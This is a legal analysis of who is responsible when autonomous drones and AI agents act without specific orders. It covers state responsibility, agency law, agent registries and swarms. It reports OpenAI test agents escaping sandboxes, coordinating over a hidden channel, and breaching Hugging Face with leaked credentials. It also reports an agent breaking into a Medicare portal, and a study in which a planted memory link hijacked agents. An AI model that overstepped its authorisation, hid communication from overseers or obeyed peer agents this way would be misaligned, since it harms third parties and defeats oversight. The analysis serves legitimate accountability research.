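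If the prohibition required an intention to use force against the particular country harmed, the neutral country would have no claim under Article 2(4) for its generators. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that international law is moving away from such a requirement. He counts Buchan among the scholars who stress objective standards. States including Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences and rarely ask for proof that anyone intended them. Marques would hold a state responsible for harm that was reasonably foreseeable when it deployed the system. The Stuxnet worm, for example, spread beyond the systems it was reportedly built to attack, so a state that releases self-spreading software today can hardly claim that such a spread was unforeseeable. Marques would also hold a state responsible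 when its AI system is tricked by a well-known method, and would excuse the state only if the trick was highly sophisticated or unprecedented.

This is a sensible standard, but a lot depends on how broadly lawyers describe the risk. The cyber unit could easily have foreseen that its agent might leave the fuel depot. It may not have foreseen that the agent would get into the neutral country's grid through the laptop of a maintenance contractor who also had access to the port. If the state had to foresee the route, a more inventive agent would give it a better excuse. It should be enough that the state could foresee the kind of harm.

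A state might also plead *force majeure*, meaning an event beyond its control that made it impossible to meet its obligation. Article 23 of the International Law Commission's rules excludes this defence if the state helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. The defence would probably fail on both grounds if the state's army released an agent knowing that it could behave unpredictably.

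Many intrusions cause too little damage to count as force, but they may still violate another state's sovereignty. Tsvetelina van Benthem, writing for EJIL: Talk! in 2026, takes up this problem in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*. One example there is a defensive AI system that launches an operation inside another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The legal question is again whether the rule requires intent or some other mental element. If it does, a state could more easily avoid responsibility when its officers know little about what their agent is doing.

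### Where the chain ends

All of these rules require that someone act for a state or that a state accept what was done. When the dead trader's agent blacked out the town, it was not acting for a state, and no state accepted what it did. The trader was not a state organ, took no instructions from a government, and wanted only to make money on electricity. Article 9 covers people who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed, and a tribunal applied that principle to the Revolutionary Guards who ran immigration checks at Tehran airport after the 1979 revolution. It would not make the blackout an act of a state either, because the article, like Article 8, refers to a "person or group of persons".

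Article 11 refers only to conduct and has no such wording, so a government could arguably make an ownerless agent's acts its own by adopting them. A government losing a war might be tempted to claim the radar agent's successes. It would then be responsible to the enemy for anything the agent had done that would have been unlawful for the state to do. But adoption would not enable the government to give the agent orders, so the agent would still have no responsible commander.

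A state that does not adopt an agent's acts as its own may still have a duty to prevent serious harm to other countries from its territory. In the leading case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court inferred this knowledge from evidence such as Albania's close watch on the channel, and said that control of the waters did not prove it.

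The same reasoning could apply to the computers on which an ownerless agent runs. Suppose the trader's agent runs on rented servers in a neighbouring country. That country probably broke no duty on the night of the first blackout, because it had no reason to know about the agent. If the power company's government then sends it the server addresses and asks for help, but it does nothing and the agent blacks out the town again, it may be in breach from the second blackout onwards. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The neighbour would be responsible for its own failure to act, but the blackout would still not count as anyone's attack.

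A state's duty to deal with an agent it knows is operating on its territory creates a much weaker link between them than belonging to a party does. Jordan was not responsible for the Popular Front merely because the organisation had operated on its soil, and hosting a server does not turn an agent into the host's fighter. Governments disagree about whether the duty applies to computer networks. France and Germany accept that it does, while Britain has said that state practice has not yet established a specific rule. Where the duty applies, it requires reasonable efforts, not success. If the agent has copied itself to servers in thirty countries, each government has to deal only with the copies it knows about on its own territory, and the agent may survive even if all thirty comply.

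## Recent cases of agents acting without orders, run through the test

The power company's blackout is invented, but since 2024 autonomous drones have killed people and AI agents have broken into computers in ways that nobody specifically ordered. Only the drone attacks happened in a war, so the combatant test can apply to the computer intrusions only by analogy, with its questions about command and allegiance asked about companies instead of armies.

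### Drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia

In 2024 a swarm of ten autonomous drones dived into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two Russian soldiers whom AI had identified as targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, thinks this was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" inside the chosen area.

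The combatant test is fairly easy to apply to Bakhmut. The Ukrainian side chose the area and launched the drones, and Ukraine is a party to the war. If soldiers launched them, as seems likely, they were combatants using equipment, and Russia could not lawfully punish them for the deaths. If the manufacturer's staff launched them, they may have been civilians with no right to fight. Using drones rather than a mortar does not change the legal status of either group.

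A harder case is the Russian drone guided by experimental AI that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Forensic analysis showed that it had flown with no link to an operator, so nobody could have called it off.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably and out of sight. That is probably right about criminal trials, but the operators were still combatants if they belonged to Russia's armed forces, and Russia would still be responsible for what its forces did. The test settles whose drone it was,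 but not whether anyone had authorised an attack that ended beside a shelter.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access.

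OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) gives a fuller account. Each task required an agent to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stuck agents began looking for answers elsewhere. They found flaws in a service inside OpenAI, used it to reach the internet, and left one another messages through a channel that nobody had given them. Between 10 and 12 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they hoped to find the solutions. Most already had the hidden answer but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

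Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of the agents recognised this. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued towards the goal. Another paused because its user had asked it to exploit the test target, not an outside company. A different agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitating agent took this order as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give one. Some agents that read the messages refused to take part.

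Hugging Face and OpenAI both had the power to stop the intrusion. Hugging Face detected the activity and shut it down on its own servers. OpenAI could have ended the test runs at any time, but began to do so only on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message channel and the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI also has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

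On 16 July, Hugging Face published a notice about the attack, reporting that the language model behind it was "still not known", according to the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Until then, Hugging Face could not name the intruder's principal, just as the power company could not on the morning after the blackout.

By the software version of military discipline, OpenAI did some things right. It had tested its sandbox, although the agents found a way out. Once it knew about the break-in, it deactivated the model mainly responsible and blocked its researchers from accessing it. But it supervised the agents poorly, since the first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, more than two months before the alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in. When Judge Ellis ruled on the Taliban, he looked at how command worked in practice. By that standard, OpenAI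 had the means to command these agents but was not really commanding them.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had asked each model to break into another machine on its network and retrieve a secret, a common exercise in security training.

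Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, had left the internet available. The models mistook the outside systems for part of the exercise and got in through common weaknesses such as poor passwords. Two of the three organisations didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm and suspended any cyber tests that could reach the public internet. In September it revealed a fourth case (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

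Claude was following orders in the three cases from July, so it would be misleading to call them disobedience. Anthropic ordered a break-in but was wrong about what Claude would be breaking into. A more obedient model would have done the same. Similarly, if an army orders a platoon to storm a mock village on a training ground but gives it directions to a real one, the platoon has followed its orders, and the people who gave the directions are at fault.

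Meta similarly blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing for letting a model reach the internet and hack another company, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Google made a comparable disclosure in September.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the Australian case, based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other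 personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

Nobody stopped the agent, because nobody knew what it was doing. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for public tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

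Nothing in the task suggested an attack. A person who asks a human research assistant for figures on medical spending doesn't need to forbid break-ins, because the assistant would know not to commit them. The agent was still doing its job in the sense that it was looking for the data OpenAI wanted, but it used means OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI could hardly claim to have been supervising the agent as a commander would, since it took nearly eight weeks to learn that the agent had broken into a foreign government's systems.

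### An owner but no order

In all these cases, an identifiable army or company set the machine to work, so each system had a principal under agency law. But nobody chose the particular harm. The Ukrainians selected a field, and the Russians selected a set of fuel tanks. Anthropic ordered a break-in, but only into machines it believed were part of a simulation.

The companies would still fail the combatant test if we applied it literally, because they belong to no party to a conflict. The comparison is useful only if we instead ask the looser question of whether some person or company acknowledges the agent as its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

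But that is very weak evidence of whether the principal authorised the act. The test was deliberately designed to leave this question largely out for human armies. That works because a court can try a soldier who shoots a prisoner against orders, but no court can try an AI agent for exceeding its orders. OpenAI has begun retraining its models to stay within their tasks, but that does not settle who should be held responsible for what they did at Hugging Face.

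The way these cases came to light also partly explains why every agent had a known owner. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the Medicare breach and Anthropic's first three incidents by searching their own records, and then told the victims. An ownerless agent has no company to do this, so these incidents are poor evidence that such agents are rare. Hugging Face caught its intruder without help, but might still be looking for the owner if OpenAI had kept quiet. The Israeli court in the Kassem case gave great weight to whether a government accepted responsibility for its irregulars. Investigators of AI agents seem to depend on the same kind of admission, which a less forthcoming owner could withhold.

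### Whether anyone intended to hack

American officials have mostly asked whether a human meant to commit a crime. Tucker reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney general Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law.

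The most obvious law to use is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 40-year-old statute that makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, sees no sign that any company told its agents to enter another network. He thinks that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles, is more open to charges. He says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might prosecute one to deter others.

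Raj's argument seems stronger, at least under this Act. One provision covers reckless damage, but only if someone first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. If a human tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to get a better test score, prosecutors could have charged the tester. They could probably have charged OpenAI too, because American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on the job and partly for the company's benefit. If an AI agent does the same thing, no employee is guilty, so both charges fail. Sokhansanj (2026) likewise observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

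Patel's approach would therefore apply to the foreign intelligence service that ordered a blackout, but to none of the companies that disclosed a hack in 2026. Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, instead compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner does not intend the tiger to hurt anyone, but is responsible because he knew that it could. On that view, a court should look at what the company knew and what precautions it took, roughly as it would with a commander.

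California took a similar position in a civil case in November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

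The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Miller, the army lawyer, argued that the same fault can surprise a commander only once. If many of those incidents came before July and staff knew about them, OpenAI could hardly call the Hugging Face break-in a surprise. If OpenAI discovered most of them only in its later review, they show that its monitoring was weak but not that it ignored a warning.

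Australia is considering a change to its criminal law. After the Medicare breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined criminal offences as part of its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations, which include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence would resemble command responsibility, because a company that had not done enough to stop a hack could be guilty without intending it.

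### What an agent has authority to do

Agency law directly addresses the question that the combatant test neglects. Under the usual American rule, an agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. This rule separates the hacking cases fairly well, provided that software can be said to have beliefs. Anthropic's models had good reason to think that Anthropic wanted them to break in. The agent that called the Hugging Face attack "arguably unauthorized" plainly had no such reason, and the "GO" message could not give any agent authority because it did not come from OpenAI. The Medicare agent had authority to look for figures, but the research request gave it no reason to think that the person asking wanted it to break in.

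A principal does not escape liability just because its agent lacked authority. Employers commonly have to pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even acts the employer had forbidden. If a delivery driver crashes while speeding, the employer pays because the driver was still making deliveries. The employer usually does not pay if the driver crashes after taking the van on holiday. The Medicare agent looks like the speeding driver. So do most of the agents at Hugging Face, which were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them. But OpenAI found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the others. One of the agents wrote in its reasoning, "We've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Under the ordinary rule, the agents that stopped working on their own tasks are closer to the driver on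 holiday.

It would be odd to excuse a company for that reason. The holiday exception exists because employees have private lives that are none of their employer's business, and an AI agent has no private life. Its goals come from its training, its instructions or something it came across while running, and in a company's own test the company is responsible for nearly all of that. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

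Blycha and colleagues cite that decision, among others, to argue that a deployer cannot use an agent's unpredictability as a defence. The law generally requires only that the deployer could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, and the published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable. The argument is convincing for anyone who deploys an agent now, but weaker against Anthropic for the break-ins of April 2026, which happened before any of these incidents were disclosed.

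Agency law is also less settled than these rules suggest. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning to investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions would bind the user or the business that deployed it. Some banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, partly because they cannot check what a customer has authorised an agent to do.

### Registering agents in advance

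Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agent had attacked it, and Services Australia did not know for almost three months that there had been an attack. Blycha and colleagues propose establishing who is responsible for an agent before it acts. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would record each AI system and link it to at least one identified person or company. The companies that build agents would not run the registry, so that they would not be supervising themselves.

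Registration would identify the owner, and other parts of the design deal with authority. Each agent would have a machine-readable legal document setting out what it may do. Before the agent took an action covered by the document, attached software would check the action and block it if it fell outside the document's terms. When the agent dealt with another organisation, it would present a credential that the organisation could verify. The owner's authority would therefore be on record before the agent acted, so nobody would have to reconstruct it from emails and server logs. The design also includes a way to revoke an agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch.

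Such credentials could also expire unless the owner renewed them, and organisations could refuse any agent that had stopped reporting to the registry. These rules would be especially useful when an agent's owner has died, because they would work even if the registry did not know about the death. In the trader's case, the agent's credentials would have expired, and within weeks the electricity exchange and the server company would have turned it away. It would have lost its income long before it reached the power company.

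It is less clear that AULA would have prevented the intrusions of 2026, because an intruder does not present its own credential. The agents at Hugging Face used real users' credentials, and the Medicare agent came in through a public website. A check on each action would have been more relevant, but the check is itself software, and the OpenAI agents had already got around one set of controls. In Anthropic's tests, the written authority would probably have contained the same mistake as the instructions, since everyone believed the machines within reach were simulated.

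Registration might still have helped trace those agents. Anthropic's models thought they were in an exercise and had no obvious reason to hide. If their network traffic had carried a registered identifier, the three organisations could have found out whose models they were, although two of the organisations would first have had to notice the intrusion. An agent that knows it is trespassing has more reason to remove the identifier, so this kind of tracing works best when the intrusion is accidental.

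Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction in harm depends on how many participants register, and they have begun supercomputer simulations to measure the benefit. They also regard unregistered agents that can copy themselves as a threat to economic stability. They cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to replicate without access to a data centre. A programmer who wants an agent to act for itself has no reason to register it, and could register it to a shell company. The foreign intelligence service would not register its agent honestly either.

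A registry would in effect bring back the government commission that Lieber's Code mentioned and the Brussels conference left out of its conditions. A commission is good evidence that a fighter has a principal, but the lack of one proves much less. If the power company searched the registry after the blackout and found nothing, it would know that the agent was unregistered, but not whether the agent belonged to a foreign government or to nobody.

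## Swarms and groups of agents with no central command

A registry helps investigators only if there is one agent to look up. Suppose four hundred agents helped cause the power company's blackout. One found a password and posted it where other agents could read it, another used the password to map the control network, and the rest sent the network so many commands that the breakers tripped. The company could trace any one of them and still not know who, if anyone, had attacked it.

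Courts have faced this problem with human rebellions, which often begin as scattered bands. Judges have had to decide when the bands have become a group that can be a party to a war.

### When a human group counts as organised

Most of the case law concerns civil wars. Violence inside a state is an armed conflict only if it is intense and protracted enough and the rebels form an organised armed group. Otherwise it is a matter for the police. The signs of organisation therefore help to decide whether the laws of war apply, but they give nobody a right to fight. Lawyers have said so little about how much organisation Article 4(A)(2) of the Third Geneva Convention requires that these signs are still worth applying to the combatant test, though only by analogy.

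In its judgment on Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski, whom prosecutors had charged with crimes against ethnic Albanian villagers in Macedonia in 2001, ICTY (2008) sorted the signs from its earlier cases into five groups:

- a command structure, such as a headquarters, ranks, and a high command that appoints commanders and authorises attacks;
- organised operations, which may involve following a single strategy, coordinating units or holding territory;
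- logistics, including recruits, training, weapons, uniforms and radios;
- discipline, meaning rules of conduct, training in them and some way of enforcing them;
- the ability to speak with one voice, for example by negotiating a ceasefire.

The judges in the case of the Kosovo commander Ramush Haradinaj said that no single sign of organisation is essential, in a passage quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In the earlier Limaj case, the judges rejected the defence's argument that a group must have a way of punishing breaches of the rules, and held that "some degree of organisation" was enough. But the leaders must have enough control over the members for the group to carry out its basic duties of humane treatment. A Belgian military court found that the armed groups in Somalia in 1993 fell below even this standard, because they were anarchic and had no responsible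 command.

A group can be fairly disorganized and still pass. The Limaj judges found that the Kosovo Liberation Army was fighting an armed conflict with Serbian forces by the end of May 1998, according to *The First Trial of Former Members of the Kosovo Liberation Army* (2006). Evidence in the Haradinaj judgment, also from the ICTY (2008), describes how the army got its weapons a few weeks earlier. Village commanders sent unarmed young men to Haradinaj, who sent them on to contacts in Albania, and two or three armed soldiers escorted them home over the mountains. One volunteer who did not yet belong to the army came back in a column of about 420 people, with Kalashnikovs loaded onto horses. A witness estimated that the army had up to 3,000 men in units and another 6,000 to 8,000 armed men who joined in occasionally.

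The National Liberation Army, the Macedonian rebel group in the Boškoski case, moved supplies by tractor, donkey and mule and could not give every fighter a uniform, according to extracts in the ICRC's *The Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski*. It had written rules, but the judges saw no direct evidence that these had reached all its units. At the start of 2001 it consisted mainly of small local groups acting largely on their own initiative. The judges were satisfied that it was organised by August, partly because it could recruit and arm its members and had forced the government to commit the full force of its army. It could also make agreements. Foreign negotiators dealt with its leader, Ali Ahmeti, and it disarmed and disbanded as it had promised NATO.

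The judges asked whether the rebels' leaders had ordered the attacks or the members had decided on them on their own. They refused to infer from the rebels' frequent crimes that nobody was in charge. A massacre carried out on orders is evidence of organisation, so a group can meet the organisation threshold and still fail the combatant test, which also requires respect for the laws of war.

### Groups that meet only online

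The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations written by experts at the invitation of CCDCOE, considers groups whose members, unlike the rebels in Kosovo and Macedonia, never meet in person. In the 2017 edition, the experts agreed that meeting only online does not by itself prevent a group from being organised. They were less sure about discipline, because the laws of war are hard to enforce without physical contact, and they disagreed about whether this difficulty disqualifies an online group.

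The experts also considered people who act in parallel. If a thousand strangers independently use malicious software and a list of targets from the same website, they do not form an organised armed group, even though they share a purpose. Most of the experts thought a group must operate as a unit. Others would have looked for informal leadership that suggests targets and maintains a stock of tools.

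The IT Army of Ukraine falls between a crowd of strangers and an organised unit. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov appealed for volunteers on Twitter and directed them to a Telegram channel. The channel published lists of Russian targets and soon had about 300,000 subscribers. Most participants flooded Russian websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. Stefan Soesanto, a researcher in Zurich, concluded in 2022 that a smaller core team was behind the channel, probably with links to Ukrainian defence and intelligence.

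The IT Army does well on logistics and organised operations, since it supplied both the software and the targets. It is weakest on discipline, because its administrators could remove a volunteer from the channel but did not know who most of the volunteers were and could not punish them. In October 2023, after two ICRC advisers published eight rules for civilian hackers, a spokesman told the BBC that the IT Army would make its best efforts to follow them. To some extent, this shows the group speaking with one voice, but Ahmeti's promises were more credible because his fighters had commanders who could find them.

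Automation partly made up for this weakness. Volunteers could install software that fetched the current targets automatically, so they only had to leave a computer running. If the administrators took a hospital off the list, every computer using the software would stop attacking it, whatever its owner wanted. But the administrators still couldn't stop a volunteer from choosing other targets, so they had more control over the computers than over the people.

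### Armed groups that rely on machines

An armed group that replaces its fighters with autonomous weapons might become easier or harder to control. Radin and Coats (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict*, ask whether such a group could stop counting as organised. They give three reasons for requiring organisation. The requirement keeps private acts of violence out of the laws of war. It also reflects a time when only a coordinated group could cause violence on the scale of a war. Its most important purpose, in their view, is to ensure that a group can comply with the law.

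The argument from scale is weaker when machines do the fighting. Radin and Coats imagined rebels using 3D printers to make swarms of tiny armed drones, so that a few people could do what once took hundreds. They expected such a group to need fewer ranks and a simpler supply system, because drones can man a roadblock without food, barracks or pay. They did not think this simplicity mattered legally, and suggested that a simple group might find it easier to obey the law.

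Radin and Coats were less certain about very small groups. If five people with enough drones can fight a government, their violence may need the same regulation as any other civil war. But the law uses the word "party", which implies a collective, and Radin and Coats doubted that its drafters had five people in mind. If five were enough, the requirement of organisation would mean very little.

Control matters most for AI agents. A commander may judge an attack lawful at launch, but the situation can change after that. If the group cannot adjust the weapon and the weapon cannot adapt, the attack may become unlawful. Using a few such weapons would lead only to breaches of particular rules. But Radin and Coats argue that a group that relied on them throughout its operations could lose the structural ability to comply with the laws of war, and so might no longer count as an organised armed group.

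That seems right as an account of what organisation is for, but it means a group could fall outside the laws of war because its weapons were out of control, which is when those laws are most needed. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to the people involved. By the same reasoning, a group with no people would have an even weaker claim to be covered by the laws of war than the group of five, since Radin and Coats assume throughout that some human decides to deploy the weapons.

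Radin and Coats also noticed a problem with counting violence that destroys only machines as fully as violence that kills people. Two sets of drones wrecking each other could then help to start an armed conflict in the legal sense, and a government could lawfully kill people for belonging to the group that owned the drones, although nobody had yet died. Radin and Coats left the question open, but this problem is a good reason for caution before treating clashes between AI agents as a war.

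### Coordination and command

The members of a group coordinate when they adjust to one another to achieve some result. Cyclists in a racing pack keep their distance and take turns at the front, often without anybody giving an order. A group is under command when somebody can make its members do what they otherwise would not, such as stop when they are about to win. The combatant test also requires that person to be responsible for them.

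An army unit can command a drone swarm even if no drone in it leads the others. Suppose a unit launches fifty such drones at an enemy airfield. Each drone broadcasts its position and the enemy aircraft it has selected as its target, and the others select different targets. When the defenders shoot down ten drones, the remaining forty divide up the targets again. The officers who launched the swarm chose the airfield, set the time limit and decided what the drones should do if they lost contact, even though the swarm looks leaderless from the airfield.

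On the tribunal's indicators, the unit is organised, rather than the swarm, because the unit has ranks, supplies and rules, and its government can agree to a ceasefire on its behalf. Like the ten drones used near Bakhmut, the fifty are equipment, and how they divide the work does not change whose attack it is. Grimal and Pollard describe another design, in which a central "queen" directs the other machines. The queen is not a responsible commander either, because it cannot be held accountable for anything. A swarm that officers can recall at any moment is under better command, even without a queen, than one whose queen nobody can reach.

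In a joint operation, an allied army might launch its own swarm at the same airfield, and the two swarms might exchange targets. One army's drone may then take over a target that an officer in the other army had ruled out. Both swarms still pass the test because each army has a chain of command, but the officers would need to agree beforehand whose restrictions apply and who can call off the whole attack.

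### Agents that trigger one another

No such agreement exists among agents that meet by chance. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from early that year with six AI agents on separate virtual machines. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat service, and they could run commands and rewrite their own instruction files. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also send it messages. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

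The agents influenced one another in ways that nobody had planned. A researcher who owned neither Ash nor Flux told the two agents to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which the researcher had not asked for, and Flux set up a program to keep checking for Ash's messages indefinitely.

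In another case, an outsider planted a link to a "constitution" in an agent's memory. The outsider could edit the document at any time to change the agent's instructions. The agent then sent the link to a second agent without being asked, which gave the outsider a way to influence both.

The agents' influence on each other could also be useful. A researcher asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher's request looked like an attempt at manipulation. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. No human had written that policy, although Mira asked their owner for guidance.

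This looks a little like discipline, because one member of a group corrected another. But Doug had no authority over Mira, who could have ignored the warning. Agreement between agents is also not always good evidence that they are right. When a researcher emailed both agents claiming to be their real owner and to have lost control of his accounts, they rightly dismissed the claim, and each was reassured by the other's judgement. But both had checked the claim by asking the chat account that he said was stolen.

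The owners kept a good deal of control over individual agents. One agent, Ash, spent more than an hour promising an aggrieved researcher that it would leave the chat server, but when its owner told it to stay, it agreed at once. The owner could therefore command Ash, at least when he was paying attention, even though the agents as a group had no commander.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility becomes diffuse when one agent's action triggers another's and the second affects a human. They found responsibility hard to assign even when only one agent was involved. In one case, an agent called Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a secret, at the request of someone who was not its owner. The researchers ask whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access, the company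 that trained the model, or the agent itself, but they do not choose among them.

They say that these chains of causes have no clear precedent in single-agent or traditional software systems. Courts have dealt with similar problems in accidents among humans. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, and the Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could show that he was not to blame. A court could treat the careless owners of two agents similarly. This would compensate a victim, but it would not give the agents a commander, just as neither hunter could give the other orders.

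The study shows that agents can affect one another, but it gives little evidence of how often they do. Humans started most of what happened, and the agents rarely took the initiative even when told to act autonomously, partly because their scheduling software kept failing. Doug and Mira also had the same owner. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together much more actively, but they all belonged to OpenAI, which could have shut them down.

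Suppose instead that the agents have different owners. Three hundred volunteers in a dozen countries support one side in a war, and each runs an agent that reads and writes on a shared message board. One agent posts details of a flaw in the enemy's railway signalling system, another writes a program to exploit it, and sixty more run the program. The trains stop, including a hospital train full of wounded soldiers.

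The volunteers' agents would do fairly well on organised operations and logistics. They work together more than the strangers who download tools from the same website, because each agent builds on what the others have done. But the group has no command structure. Each owner can switch off one agent and has no say over the other 299. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire, nobody could accept it for the group, so someone would have to persuade all 300 owners individually. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts would probably conclude that this is not an organised armed group.

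Every agent in this example has a principal, but the attack as a whole has none. The combatant test would apply to each volunteer separately, and each would fail because a lone volunteer has no commander and belongs to no militia. The result would change if one side's army took over the message board, chose the targets and could exclude any agent that ignored its instructions. The army would then be doing what the IT Army's administrators did with their list of targets, and the volunteers might start to resemble militia members.

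### Copies of one ownerless agent

Suppose the agent that spent a year disabling military radars, and whose programmer deleted the passwords, has made a hundred copies of itself. The copies run on rented servers in different countries. They all have the same code and goal and share what they learn through a common file, but nobody can give any of them an order.

The copies would do well on most of the tribunal's indicators. They follow a single strategy, and each knows which radars the others are attacking. They can recruit by making more copies, and training is not a problem because every copy starts with the same abilities. Their rules reach every member, which the Macedonian rebels could not show about their own rules. The copies might even be able to speak with one voice. If one wrote to both governments and offered to stop during a ceasefire, the others might well reason the same way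 and stop too.

It is harder to say whether the copies have any command. One could argue that their shared code serves as a command, since it determines what every copy does. But nobody can correct the copies, just as nobody can correct the original agent, and if the code contains a mistake about hospitals, all hundred copies will make it.

Shared code also does not guarantee that copies will keep agreeing. In *Agents of Chaos*, Flux read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for a second copy's, and began to publish its source code so the two could compare. The confusion took about six minutes to sort out. Copies that had spent months in different networks, gathering different information, could disagree about what a ceasefire covered.

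The copies might solve some of these problems by voting. If a majority could change the common rules and shut down a copy that broke them, the group would have a kind of council. Lawyers could argue about whether this is enough. The judges in the Boškoski case thought an organised group needs some hierarchy and a leadership with authority over its members. Under the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on civil wars that Radin and Coats discuss, a group needs responsible command but not necessarily a hierarchy like a regular army's.

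If organisation matters mainly because it makes compliance possible, a voting system that reliably corrected a group's members would serve that purpose better than many rebel armies have. The group would still fail the combatant test, because its voting members include no person whom a court could try or a government could hold to a promise. The indicators of organisation largely measure how well a group can fight and act as a unit, and software may do both very well without anyone answering for it.

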